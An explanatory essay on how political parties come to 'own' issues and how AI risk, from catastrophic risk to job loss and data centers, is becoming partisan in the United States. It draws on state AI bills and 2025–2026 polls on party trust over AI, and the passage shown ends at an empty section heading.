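# How AI risk becomes owned by political parties, and what that means for safety policy

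## What does it mean for a party to own an issue?

Issue ownership is a political science term for a lasting link in voters' minds between a party and a public problem. For decades, voters in the United States have linked health care with the Democratic Party and taxes with the Republican Party, and have told pollsters that each party handles its issue better than the other does. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer political issue. People fear harms from it ranging from lost jobs to the deaths of very large numbers of people, and lawmakers have begun to write rules against some of these harms. A party that came to own those fears would have a reason to act on them, but its rival might then start to treat safety rules as the other side's cause. Political scientists developed the theory behind both possibilities by studying older issues.

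Much of their evidence comes from the United States, where two parties hold almost every national office. The left-of-center Democrats tend to favor regulation and social spending, while the right-of-center Republicans tend to favor lower taxes and fewer rules for business. Congress, the national legislature, consists of the House of Representatives, whose 435 members are all elected every two years, and the Senate, whose 100 members serve staggered six-year terms. A bill needs a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 senators to end debate, so a party can rarely pass a major law alone unless the law fits the special rules for budget bills. The fifty states also pass their own laws, which Congress can override through a power called preemption.

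### Valence issues and position issues

In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs pictured voters spread along a line from left to right, each voting for the nearest party. Two parties that both want a majority should then move toward the voter in the middle. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, objected that this picture fit the evidence on how electorates respond to politics very poorly. Much of what voters judge parties on has no left or right, since no candidate campaigns for corruption or a recession. Stokes called these matters valence issues. Nearly everyone wants the same result, and parties compete on who can deliver it. On a position issue, parties disagree about which result they want, and so do voters. Stokes counted Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a position issue.

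A single subject can contain both valence and position issues. *Party strategies* (Magyar, Wagner and Zur, 2023) gives the example of the economy. Everyone prefers a strong economy to a weak one, so how well it is doing is a valence issue, but whether to strengthen it by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting them is a position issue.

Issue ownership applies mainly to valence issues. In *Partisan Priorities*, a 2013 book on American parties, Egan limits the idea to "consensus issues", where liberals and conservatives share a goal and agree that the federal government should spend money on reaching it. Examples of such goals are clean air, safe streets and good schools. Liberals and conservatives don't share a goal on abortion or guns, so no stance on them improves a party's reputation with everyone.

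### Why a party changes the subject

Budge and Farlie (1983), in *Explaining and Predicting Elections*, concluded from postwar elections in twenty-three democracies that a party gains little by debating an issue on which voters already prefer its rival, because the debate keeps that issue in view. If voters think the rival is better on hospitals but trust the party on crime, the party does better to talk about crime. As a result, parties end up "talking past each other".

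*Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study* (Petrocik, 1996) applied the argument to American presidential campaigns. Petrocik argues that most voters want a problem fixed and leave the method to the party with the best reputation for fixing it. A campaign therefore does little to change what voters think of each party's abilities, but it can change an issue's salience, meaning how much it matters to voters compared with other issues. Petrocik tested this on the elections from 1960 to 1992, using news reports, voters' statements of the country's most important problems, and their votes. Candidates stressed different problems. Election results followed the problems that voters named, and those concerns helped explain individual votes even after Petrocik controlled for the usual predictors.

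But parties avoid each other's issues less than Budge and Farlie supposed. Dolezal, Ennser-Jedenastik and colleagues (2013), in *How parties compete for votes*, coded every party manifesto from the Austrian elections of 2002, 2006 and 2008. Parties gave extra space to issues they owned, but in most cases they also confronted their rivals on the same issues. Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere (2015), in *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership*, list many studies with similar results. Several of the explanations they collect point to circumstances in which a problem already dominates politics, so that ignoring it also hurts a party.

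### What the reputation rests on

Petrocik traced a party's reputation to its "history of attention, initiative, and innovation" on a problem, which leads voters to see the party as more sincere and committed. This leaves open whether voters are rewarding the party's policies, its results, or simply the priority it gives the problem.

Egan tried to determine whether a party owns an issue because of its policies, its results or its priorities, using thousands of survey questions about which party handles an issue better, along with records of lawmaking and spending. Only priorities fit the evidence. Party members, from leaders to ordinary supporters, ranked their party's owned issues above others, and in office the parties passed major laws and spent money on them. Policies did not explain ownership, because over several decades the typical voter was more likely to agree with Republicans on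 jobs, which Democrats own, and with Democrats on foreign policy, which Republicans own. Results did not explain it either, since national conditions on an owned issue did not detectably improve when its owner held power.

The Republican advantage on taxes shows how a party acquires such a reputation. Republican policy had once centered on balanced budgets. In the 1970s, anti-tax activists allied themselves with the party, and in 1978 Californians approved strict limits on property tax. A tax-cutting bill that had little chance in Congress in 1977 became the centerpiece of President Reagan's program four years later. Republicans consistently led on taxes in surveys from 1981 to 2012. President Clinton, a Democrat, proposed his own tax cuts in the 1990s, but this barely reduced the Republican lead.

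Egan also found that activists are especially rigid on the issues their party owns, and that lawmakers respond less to shifts in public opinion on those issues than on others. A party that owns an issue is more likely to act on it but less responsive to public opinion about it, and both tendencies matter to anyone who hopes a party will adopt AI safety as its cause.

Other scholars dispute parts of this. *How political parties' issue ownerships reduce to spatial proximity*, a study of several countries over time, reports that the party that sides with the median voter owns the issue, and that emphasis helps only by making the party's position believable. If that is right, a party comes to own an issue by adopting the position most voters already hold, and years of committee work matter little unless they publicize its position. Egan's evidence is more direct for the United States because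 it includes cases where the owner kept the issue despite holding the less popular policy.

Researchers also disagree about how long ownership lasts. Egan's figures, grouped by decade, show that most issues have kept the same owner since the 1970s. Green and Jennings, in a comparative book on party competence, found that parties regularly gain and lose ownership of particular issues. These findings may differ partly because of the time span, since a decade's average hides a bad two years. The choice of issue also explains part of the difference. Petrocik, Benoit and Hansen (2003), in *Issue Ownership and Presidential Campaigning, 1952-2000*, distinguish performance issues, such as the state of the economy or the conduct of officials. No party owns these automatically, and the advantage goes to whichever party can claim credit for good times or blame an opponent for bad ones.

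Warner reports in *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions* that American voters currently trust Democrats more on the environment, health care, education and the safety net, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defense and keeping taxes low.

### Being trusted and coming to mind

So far ownership has meant two things. A voter may think a party would do the best job on an issue, or the issue may bring that party to mind. In *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) called the first competence ownership and the second associative ownership, and measured them separately in Belgium. For competence, they asked respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how suitable each party was to deal with an issue. For association, they asked which party respondents spontaneously thought of, adding that it need not be the one whose position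 they liked best.

In a large web survey of voters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of Belgium, 95 percent thought of the Greens when they thought of the environment, but only 59 percent gave the Greens the top score for competence on it, alone or tied with another party. Across all parties and issues, association and competence had almost no correlation. Competence had a direct effect on the vote, while association had one only among people who considered the issue important, and shifted their chance of voting for a party by no more than a few percentage points. The web survey was not a representative sample, but the pattern for association held in a smaller representative survey of both main regions of the country.

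American pollsters nearly always measure competence. The classic question, from the country's long-running national election survey, asks which party respondents trust "to do a better job" on each issue. But a party's supporters tend to name it for almost every issue. In the Belgian data, voters' competence scores for a party correlated at 0.68 with how much they liked its ideas in general (1 would be a perfect match), while association scores correlated at about 0.05. Stubager (2018), in *What Is Issue Ownership and How Should We Measure It?*, ran experiments inside a national survey and concluded that the standard "best at handling" question lacks validity and needs replacing.

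Walgrave and colleagues suspect that voters may judge a party by its record on problems they care about and follow. On other problems, voters have no record to go on, so they probably answer according to how much they like the party in general. A party's lead in an early poll on an unfamiliar subject may therefore show little more than which party the respondents already liked.

The distinction also helps explain which issues a party can take from a rival. A party can improve its reputation for competence on an issue by talking about it at length, but association is harder to change. In an online experiment with Belgians, Tresch, Lefevere and Walgrave (2015), in *Steal me if you can!*, found that parties could not use campaign messages to steal issues that voters associated with another party. Talking about a rival's issue can even strengthen the rival's claim to it. Long effort sometimes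 works. The Swiss People's Party, once a small farmers' party, became the associative owner of immigration in Switzerland as it turned into a large nationalist party. With only two parties, Walgrave and colleagues expect the two kinds of ownership to overlap strongly, and Egan's American data fit that expectation. The two kinds could still diverge on an issue that neither party has worked on for long.

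### How a problem gets attention in the first place

Before a party can own a problem, politicians have to pay attention to it. Agenda-setting is the process that determines which problems they take up.

In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, a 1957 address to American political scientists, E. E. Schattschneider observed that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts and has room for very few. Institutions filter out most of them, often by providing no place to fight. The strongest conflicts then push out the weaker, so the greatest danger to any cause is a bigger and perhaps irrelevant conflict that draws the public away. Schattschneider wrote that "He who determines what politics is about runs the country", which is why opponents seldom agree on what they are arguing about.

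Schattschneider's 1960 book, *The Semisovereign People*, developed the point about scope. A fight has a few participants and a crowd of onlookers, and "the audience determines the outcome of the fight" (quoted on adambrown.info). The side losing in private therefore has a reason to bring in more people, while the winning side has a reason to keep them out. Suppose an AI company and a few worried scientists disagree over testing rules in a committee room, and the company is winning. The scientists' best move is to go to the newspapers or to a party. Going to a party widens the conflict quickly, but it also brings in people who care more about beating the other party than about testing.

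In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon asked why a proposal that has existed for years suddenly becomes law. Drawing on interviews with officials and others who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, Kingdon described three mostly separate streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem, often after a disaster or a change in a statistic. In the second, specialists draft and revise solutions, sometimes before there is a problem to solve. The third is politics, which consists of elections, the public mood, and pressure from organized groups. When the streams occasionally meet, advocates have a short window in which they can attach a ready solution to a pressing problem while politicians are willing to act. The same event can support different laws, depending on how people describe the problem. If a chatbot harms a child, one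 bill may treat the harm as a matter of product safety and another as a matter of company secrecy. A bill's account of what is wrong is its problem definition.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued that most of the time a small group of committees, agencies, lobbies and experts runs each policy area, and policy changes very little. Political scientists call such a group a policy subsystem. It survives as long as outsiders accept its view of the subject. The subsystem for American nuclear power was protected while most people saw nuclear power as cheap modern energy. It collapsed within a few years once critics had made danger the dominant image and taken the dispute to courts, state governments and other committees. On this model, policy should stay stable for long periods and then change suddenly, so a quiet decade is poor evidence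 about the next one.

### How a problem becomes partisan

None of these models requires the two parties to take opposite sides. Edward Carmines and James Stimson explained how parties come to do so in their work on issue evolution, which Hobolt and de Vries (2015) summarize and extend in *Issue entrepreneurship and multiparty competition*. Politicians compete over which issues should dominate. A party that keeps losing on the existing issues has a motive to introduce a new one and disrupt the current alignment, while the winners would rather keep competing on the issues that helped them win.

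Race was Carmines and Stimson's main case. Until the early 1960s, both American parties had supporters and opponents of civil rights for Black Americans, and an ordinary voter could not easily have said which party supported them more. Then national leaders moved apart, most visibly in 1964, when the Republican presidential candidate opposed the Civil Rights Act that a Democratic president had signed. Activists followed their leaders into opposing parties, and voters did so more slowly. Each step gave the public a clearer party cue, a signal of the party's position that its supporters use to form their own. On this account, leaders divide before the public does, so on any new issue, votes in a legislature can reveal a split that polls do not yet show.

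Hobolt and de Vries use the term issue entrepreneur for a party or politician that takes up a neglected issue and adopts a position far from the mainstream, in the hope of gaining from it. This risks splitting the party, putting off some of its voters and frightening away coalition partners. In a study of European integration in fourteen party systems from 1984 to 2006, they found that the parties most likely to take the risk were those that had lost in some way: they had never governed, had just lost votes, or stood far from the center on the main left–right dimension. Even these parties pressed the issue only where they were united on it and expected to win votes. An earlier paper, *When dimensions collide* (De Vries and Hobolt 2012), found that parties that used this strategy did better at the polls.

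In a two-party system, the party out of power is the likely issue entrepreneur. But American parties are loosely organized, and a single senator or governor with little to lose inside their own party has much the same motive to promote a new issue.

### How much ownership can move voters now

Petrocik's evidence ended in 1992, and American voters have since become far more loyal to their parties. *The Limits of Issue Ownership in a Polarized Era* (Wright, Clifford and Simas, 2022) tested how much of the effect remains. In September 2019, 1,009 American adults took a survey that first asked how well each party would handle six issues. The parties kept their familiar reputations on every issue except crime, on which they were rated about even. Democrats and Republicans each rated their own party higher on all six issues, but by a smaller margin on those the other party owned.

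*Partisanship now trumps political parties' ownership of issues among voters* (2022) then describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to one of two sets of news headlines. Most headlines in the first set concerned national security, terrorism or crime, and most in the second concerned the environment, health care or Social Security, the public pension. Respondents picked the articles they would most like to read, then chose between Donald Trump and each of four possible Democratic opponents, and between the parties' candidates for the House. The first set, mostly about Republican-owned issues, moved votes toward Republicans only among the 161 people who leaned to neither party, and within that group only among those who knew the parties' reputations.

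Splitting 161 people into two groups gives an imprecise estimate, and a few headlines are much weaker exposure than months of advertising. Few partisans probably had an open mind about Trump by 2019 anyway. Still, the result suggests that owning a new issue probably won't win over the other side's supporters, though a small shift among independents can decide a close race. The experiment also didn't test Egan's finding about government. A party's priorities can shape what Congress passes even if they change very few votes in elections.

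### The separate claims inside "AI risk"

A party could not easily own "AI risk" as a whole, because the phrase covers claims that pull in different directions.

Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The goal of preventing it is close to a pure valence issue, since no party's voters want the catastrophe. But that agreement matters less while people dispute whether the danger is real, and the remedies, from mandatory tests to an outright ban on some systems, are position issues. Catastrophic risk also doesn't fit neatly into the issues either party already owns. A Republican can present it as a matter of national security, and a Democrat can present it as another case of an industry that needs regulating.

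Job loss is closer to a performance issue. If unemployment rises, voters may blame the party in office regardless of what either party has said about AI. Data centers, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, raise a related but more local dispute over electricity, water, land and tax revenue. Some residents want the revenue while others want the land left alone, and both groups live in both parties' districts.

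Some people fear that China will build the most powerful AI first. This concern is closely related to defense, an issue on which voters already trust Republicans more, so a Republican who raises it starts with an advantage. People who fear losing to China have a reason to remove obstacles for AI companies, whereas those who fear catastrophe or mass unemployment have a reason to slow the companies down. A party that comes to own the China issue could therefore oppose the laws that the risk of catastrophe would justify. Pollsters who ask only which party is better on "AI" can't separate these concerns in their results.

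## How does a new technology become a party issue?

Several American states passed laws on AI before either national party had a clear position on it. Legislators had few party cues to follow, so their early votes help show what turns a new issue into a partisan one. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied this period by surveying state legislators and following five bills through their hearings, debates and votes.

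In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed an online questionnaire to 7,355 state legislators. Only about 2 percent responded, representing 129 offices in 44 states. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. To choose the bills, the researchers began with 19 AI measures that states enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most of these promoted AI or set up a body to study it, and only six regulated its use. The researchers focused on regulation because the parties usually disagree about it, so cooperation there is more informative. They left out one of the six, an Alabama law on facial recognition, mainly because they could not get enough of its records.

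### Four partisan triggers

The researchers looked for four "partisan triggers", features of a bill that can make legislators fall back on party loyalty. One is how the sponsor defines the problem. A sponsor who complains that nobody can see how a program reaches its decisions is raising a fairly new problem, but one who complains that the same program discriminates against Black people is raising a problem on which the parties have long disagreed.

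Another trigger is the policy tool, meaning what the bill would require of companies or the government. A Republican who shares a Democrat's worry about an algorithm may still refuse to give an agency power over it. The stakeholders who testify matter too, because legislators often know which side a civil rights group or a chamber of commerce usually takes, and treat that as a cue. The last trigger is the policy subsystem that handles the bill, meaning the people who regularly work on that issue. If a bill on police software goes to the people who regularly debate policing, they will probably divide over it as they usually do.

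### Agreement on the problem, disagreement on the tool

Sixty-five percent of the legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Given a choice of two statements, 73 percent (76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans) said that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, rather than that they would be fairly easy to address.

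The parties differed much more over what government should do. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats wanted formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred that governments monitor companies and offer incentives without binding rules, and 8 percent would have let companies regulate themselves. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building up the government's own AI expertise. They ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did among the groups worth listening to, but both parties put academics second on average as a source of advice about AI's ethical and social effects.

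Opinions on particular uses of AI followed older disputes. Fifty-one percent of Democrats but 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits. Sixty-five percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans thought the same of autonomous weapons. The parties were only three points apart on self-driving cars, which had no such history. The wording may have widened the gap on policing, since the question mentioned civil rights groups' complaint that predictive software increases arrests in minority neighborhoods.

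The sample had roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a party gap had to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant. The survey is therefore good evidence that the parties were far apart on formal regulation, but weak evidence that they agreed on when to start. Legislators who answered an email about AI were probably more interested in it than their colleagues.

### Idaho drops a test for bias

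Some Idaho courts used computer tools to estimate whether people under arrest would miss their trial or commit another crime if released. In 2019 Greg Chaney, a Republican state representative, introduced a bill to regulate these tools. In its original form, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) prohibited the use of any such tool until formal tests had shown it to be "free of bias". The tool had to predict equally well for people in legally protected groups and for everyone else, with errors balanced between them. The bill also opened the tool's data and documents to the public.

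At the committee hearing, one representative denied that the tools had the bias Chaney described. A lawyer for the state's criminal defense attorneys argued that the existing bail system was the real injustice, and that the bill would block the tools meant to replace it. Chaney and other supporters then focused more on the tools' secrecy, and Chaney proposed an amendment that removed the bias test. The amended bill passed the House 66–2 and the Senate 33–0. After the Senate made its own changes, the House approved the final version 60–0, according to *ID H0118* (2019), a page on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan. The law stops companies from claiming trade secrecy for the tools and lets defendants review the calculations behind their own scores.

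Jacobson and colleagues conclude that Idaho legislators who disputed whether criminal risk-assessment tools were racially biased could still agree on transparency. But other accounts from the time suggest that party had little to do with the dispute. KTVB's *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment* reported that a Republican and a Democrat had introduced the original version of the bill together. The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union backed the bill because of racial bias, while *House Bill 118* (Haunschild, 2019), written for the conservative Idaho Freedom Foundation, rated it favorably because it opened records to the public.

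The sponsor, Chaney, also gave a different reason for the change. In *The Criminal Justice System's Algorithms Need Transparency* (2019), Chaney recalled that the biggest pushback came when people learned that the tools could not pass the test in the bias clause. The clause would then have worked as a ban, which Chaney did not want. So Idaho is better evidence that dropping a strict requirement wins a bill votes than that talk of bias divides the parties.

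The case does show how an industry can bring Republicans to support regulation. Companies that insure bail lose business when courts release people without it, and the new tools threatened to make such releases common. The head of the American Bail Coalition, which represents these companies, was central to drafting and amending the bill. Jacobson and colleagues argue that businesses threatened by AI often have better connections in state capitals than the newer companies selling it.

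### Illinois asks for more than notice

In 2019, Illinois passed the country's first law on AI in hiring. Some employers use software to score applicants' recorded video answers. The law required employers to tell applicants about the software, explain how it worked and get their consent. Business lobbyists registered their support at a committee hearing. The first House vote was 101–3, and LegiScan's *IL HB2557* (2019) lists no votes against the final version in either chamber. But one Democrat, Representative Flowers, warned that notice alone might not prevent racial discrimination and might give employers cover to use the software.

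Democrats returned to that problem two years later. Their amendment applied to employers that relied entirely on AI to decide whom to interview in person. These employers would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and new hires to a state agency, which would look for signs of racial bias. Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended the requirement as "dipping our toe in the water", since it involved no fee or certificate. Other legislators thought even reporting would burden small businesses too much.

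The amendment passed the House 112–5 and the Senate 43–11, according to LegiScan's *IL HB0053* (2021). Jacobson and colleagues describe this as an emerging partisan divide, with a small group of Republicans opposed. The House was hardly divided, and it passed the bill on the consent calendar, which is for measures that leaders expect to be uncontroversial. But Republicans held only 18 seats in the Senate, so if all 11 opponents were Republicans, most of the party's senators voted no. The amendment had changed both the problem and the tool, and the votes don't show which change lost Republican support.

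### Colorado votes twice

In 2021 Colorado Democrats proposed a law against discrimination by insurers. Under the law, insurers may not use outside consumer data or algorithms that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability or similar characteristics, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). They must test for such discrimination and report the results to the state's insurance commissioner.

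At the hearings on Colorado's bill, ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for major changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021) lists 25 Democratic sponsors and no Republicans. The bill passed the House 41–23 and the Senate 21–14, which Jacobson and colleagues call a party-line vote. They describe the law as self-testing without enforcement, but according to the official summary, the commissioner can examine insurers and use what they submit in legal action. Colorado's Republicans were therefore voting on a much stronger bill than Republicans in Illinois were.

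The following year the Colorado legislature took up facial recognition. The new bill created a task force, restricted the technology's use by state and local agencies, and temporarily stopped public schools from signing new contracts for it. Six academics, the largest group of witnesses, testified or sent statements, all in favor. The only opponents at the hearings came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a company that sells the technology. Their customers gave them little help, and a representative of the state's police chiefs encouraged a pause on buying more of the software until there were rules for it.

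Racial discrimination came up in this debate too, but as one concern among several. The final votes were 53–12 in the House and 28–7 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CO SB113* (2022), and the supporters included some of the most vocal opponents of the insurance bill. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2022) shows that every Senate Democrat voted in favor and Republicans split seven to seven, although its party labels may reflect one senator's later change of party.

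The two Colorado votes are the most useful comparison in the study because they were in the same legislature a year apart. But the sector, the witnesses, the industry and the main complaint all changed between the votes. Republicans who distrust government surveillance could have voted for the second bill even if no academics had testified.

### Subsystem shopping

Jacobson and colleagues use the Colorado and Idaho cases to introduce what they call subsystem shopping. The sponsors of a bill on a new subject can often choose which established policy area to attach it to, and they have reason to avoid areas where the parties already fight. Political scientists had earlier described venue shopping, in which advocates move a dispute to a friendlier institution, such as from a legislature to a court. In subsystem shopping, sponsors may stay in the same legislature but change what people think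 the bill is about, which also changes who feels entitled to a say.

AI suits this strategy because it is used in so many areas. Colorado's facial recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, which made it harder to treat as another bill about crime. In Idaho, a civil liberties advocate told legislators about a 2017 lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. Some members who had opposed regulating the court tools became interested once they saw a wider problem with how the government used software.

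It is less clear how much of this the sponsors planned, because hearings show how they presented their bills but not which alternatives they considered. In Idaho, at least, it looks more like a concession than a plan, since Chaney began with the bias test and dropped it under pressure.

### Why cooperation might not last

Jacobson and colleagues think that several conditions for cooperation were temporary. As AI spread into areas such as policing and insurance, more AI bills would touch issues one party already owned. Software companies that had lobbied haphazardly would learn to do it well. Businesses threatened by AI had helped win over Republicans in Idaho, but such businesses would adapt or disappear. Legislators might also defer less to academics once the risks seemed familiar.

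The researchers also suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat could vote for a notice requirement as a first step towards stronger rules, while a Republican could vote for it because it approved the use of AI at little cost to business. Both could be satisfied until somebody proposed the next step, as happened in Illinois.

The researchers' own cases only partly support the idea of a narrowing window. Illinois became somewhat more divided between 2019 and 2021, but Colorado became less divided between 2021 and 2022. For later years, they cite polls and changes in federal policy, including a 2025 speech in Paris in which Vice President JD Vance said he was there to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety.

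The study also covered only enacted bills, so it missed any bill that died because the parties could not agree. That probably makes early AI policy look more cooperative than it was. In each of the three states, one party or the other controlled the legislature, so sponsors did not need votes from the opposing party. Idaho was the only state run by Republicans, and the bail industry's role there makes it an unusual example.

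Research on a wider set of bills supports part of the account. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found that Democrats and liberal lawmakers were more likely to support AI bills that imposed consumer protection requirements. That fits the Colorado insurance vote, in which legislators applied their existing positions on business regulation to AI.

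### Local officials after ChatGPT

In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that made AI a subject of everyday conversation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, one before the release and one after. The first questioned 524 officials in spring 2022, and the second questioned 504 a year later.

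The share of Republicans who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 percent, and the share of Democrats from 75 to 84 percent. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16, as AI was getting far more attention. Hatz and colleagues drew a separate sample each year, so they could not tell whether individuals changed their minds. In their statistical model, the parties' increases did not differ significantly, so the overall rise is more certain than the narrowing of the gap.

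These results come from a question about regulation in general, so they don't necessarily contradict the idea of a closing window. Hatz and colleagues also asked about fifteen specific policies, and Republicans were significantly less supportive of thirteen of them, including bias audits for hiring software and rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair. The exceptions were stricter data privacy rules, which 80 percent of all officials favored, and a ban on police use of facial recognition, which more officials opposed than supported. The parties differed much less in their expectations of AI's effects. As in the survey of state legislators, they shared many worries but disagreed about remedies.

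More than half of the local officials did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI. Many of their opinions were probably tentative, and a clear signal from party leaders could have changed them in either direction.

### From hiring software to frontier AI

All five state laws concerned particular uses of AI, such as setting bail or pricing insurance. None dealt with the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The survey of state legislators had no question about losing control of such systems. The closest question was about autonomous weapons, which mentioned a possible arms race and produced one of the widest party gaps.

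The four triggers could make catastrophic risk a party issue or keep it from becoming one. It is a new, technical problem that neither party owned in those years, and legislators might listen to academics about it. But a law to reduce it would probably need mandatory tests or a power to stop a model's release, and Republicans were wary of formal regulation even when they shared the concern behind it. The companies affected would also be far richer and better organized than Clearview was in Colorado. If supporters presented such a law as consumer protection, they would risk the kind of party split that Colorado's insurance bill produced.

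A bill's opponents can also choose which policy area to place it in. By 2026 the Trump administration was warning about "woke" state laws on AI. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) gives Colorado's AI act and New York's RAISE Act as examples. Colorado's act is mainly about discrimination, but the RAISE Act is a safety law for developers of frontier AI.

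## Which party do voters trust on AI, and do they follow it?

Democratic and Republican legislators had begun to disagree about AI rules by 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. If voters follow their leaders on AI as they did on civil rights, a similar split should have reached the public some years later, and part of it has. Republicans used to worry about AI more than Democrats, but by 2026 Democrats worried more. In polls from late September and early October 2026, more voters also trusted Democrats than Republicans to handle AI. But whenever pollsters offered a way to choose neither party, more people took it than chose either one.

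### Party trust in the polls

In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,081 adult citizens which party did a better job on each of 27 issues (*Party Handling of Issues*, 2025). Only 38 percent chose a party on AI, the lowest share for any issue, compared with 69 percent on health care. When NBC News asked registered voters about the parties and AI a few months later, a third considered both parties inadequate, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

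In a July survey by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, 51 percent of people agreed with neither party on AI policy, compared with 33 percent on the budget deficit and 21 percent on immigration (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). In October, 44 percent still trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, according to *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), by the progressive polling group Navigator Research.

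Other polls left fewer people undecided. In an April Fox News poll, nearly everyone picked a party, and Democrats led by five points (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In September, Republicans led by two points in a New York Times/Siena poll (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), but two weeks later Democrats led by 13 in Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Also in September, Democrats had a "significant advantage" in Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* and led in an Economist/YouGov poll (Mills and Curi, 2026, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*).

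| Poll | Dates | Sample | What people chose | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Neither, no difference or unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Dec 23–26, 2025 | 1,081 adult citizens | Party that does a better job handling AI | 18 | 20 | 63 |
| NBC News, via The Washington Times | Feb 27–Mar 3, 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Party that is better on AI | 19 | 20 | 57 |
| Fox News, via Balara | Apr 17–20, 2026 | 1,001 registered voters | Party that would better handle AI | 51 | 46 | about 3 |
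| Pew, via Daniller and colleagues | Jul 6–12, 2026 | 1,793 adults | Party they agree with on AI policy | 21 | 24 | 51 |
| New York Times/Siena, via Rothschild | Published Sep 15, 2026 | Voters | Party they trust more to handle AI | 40 | 42 | about 18 |
| Rasmussen Reports | Sep 16–17 and 20, 2026 | 1,074 likely voters | Party with the advantage on AI | ahead | behind | – |
| Economist/YouGov, via Mills and Curi | Sep 18–21, 2026 | Likely voters, from a sample of nearly 1,500 | Party they trust more to respond to AI | ahead | behind | – |
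| Quinnipiac University | Published Sep 29, 2026 | Registered voters | Party that can do a better job handling AI | 42 | 29 | 29 |
| Navigator Research | Oct 1–5, 2026 | Americans | Democrats, or "Trump and Republicans" | 32 | 23 | 44 |

Several of these leads are too small to mean much. Fox's 3-point margin of error applies to a single percentage. The gap between two parties has a larger margin, because a respondent who doesn't choose one party usually chooses the other. In a simple random sample of n people, where the parties have shares p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the gap is √[(p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n]. For the Fox poll that is √[(0.97 − 0.0025) / 1,001], or about 0.031. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of about 6 points. The true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between a Republican lead of 1 point and a Democratic lead of 11, and weighting the sample usually widens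 that range.

By the same formula, the 3-point Republican lead in the Pew survey has a margin of error of just over 3 points, so it too could be zero. In a sample of 1,000, a gap like Quinnipiac's would have a margin of about 5 points, so a 13-point lead is hard to explain by chance.

The general mood more easily explains the Democrats' lead on AI. In the same Quinnipiac poll, voters preferred a Democratic House to a Republican one by 51 to 39, a gap almost as large as the one on AI. Democrats led on all seven issues in the poll, and by 24 points on health care, which they have owned for decades. Many voters may simply have named the party they already planned to vote for. They did so without much enthusiasm, since only 22 percent approved of how Democrats in Congress were doing their job.

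The New York Times/Siena poll is harder to explain this way. Democrats led on every issue in it, including immigration and the economy, except AI. Rothschild reports that Republicans led on AI by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. Another poll within two weeks of this one showed an ordinary Democratic lead on AI.

Timing may account for some of this. Every clear Democratic lead comes from a poll taken or published after mid-September. Earlier that month, people inside AI companies had publicly warned of disaster, and President Trump had attacked those he called doomers. YouGov is the only pollster in the table with results from both before and after. It found an almost even split in December and a preference for Democrats in September, although it sampled adult citizens the first time and likely voters the second. Opinion probably moved toward Democrats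 in the fall, but the polls differ too much in wording to say how far.

More voters disapproved than approved of Trump's handling of AI. In a July poll for the news outlet Puck (2026), 30 percent approved and 47 percent disapproved. In the October Navigator Research survey, the figures were 33 and 52 percent. Navigator also named Trump in its question about party trust, which may have reduced support for Republicans.

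All of these questions measure competence ownership, or in Pew's case agreement. None of them measures associative ownership, meaning which party comes to mind when people think of AI. The best indirect evidence is how much politicians talk about the subject. Mills and Curi describe an analysis of 21 Democrats who might run for president in 2028, done for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that wants more regulation of technology companies. The Democrats' mentions of technology on the social network X nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026, and in their press releases only jobs and the economy came up more often. Parties have acquired issues in the past through sustained attention of this kind. But the releases focused most on data centers and on banning phones in schools, and a count of press releases can't show what voters noticed.

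### Worry without priority

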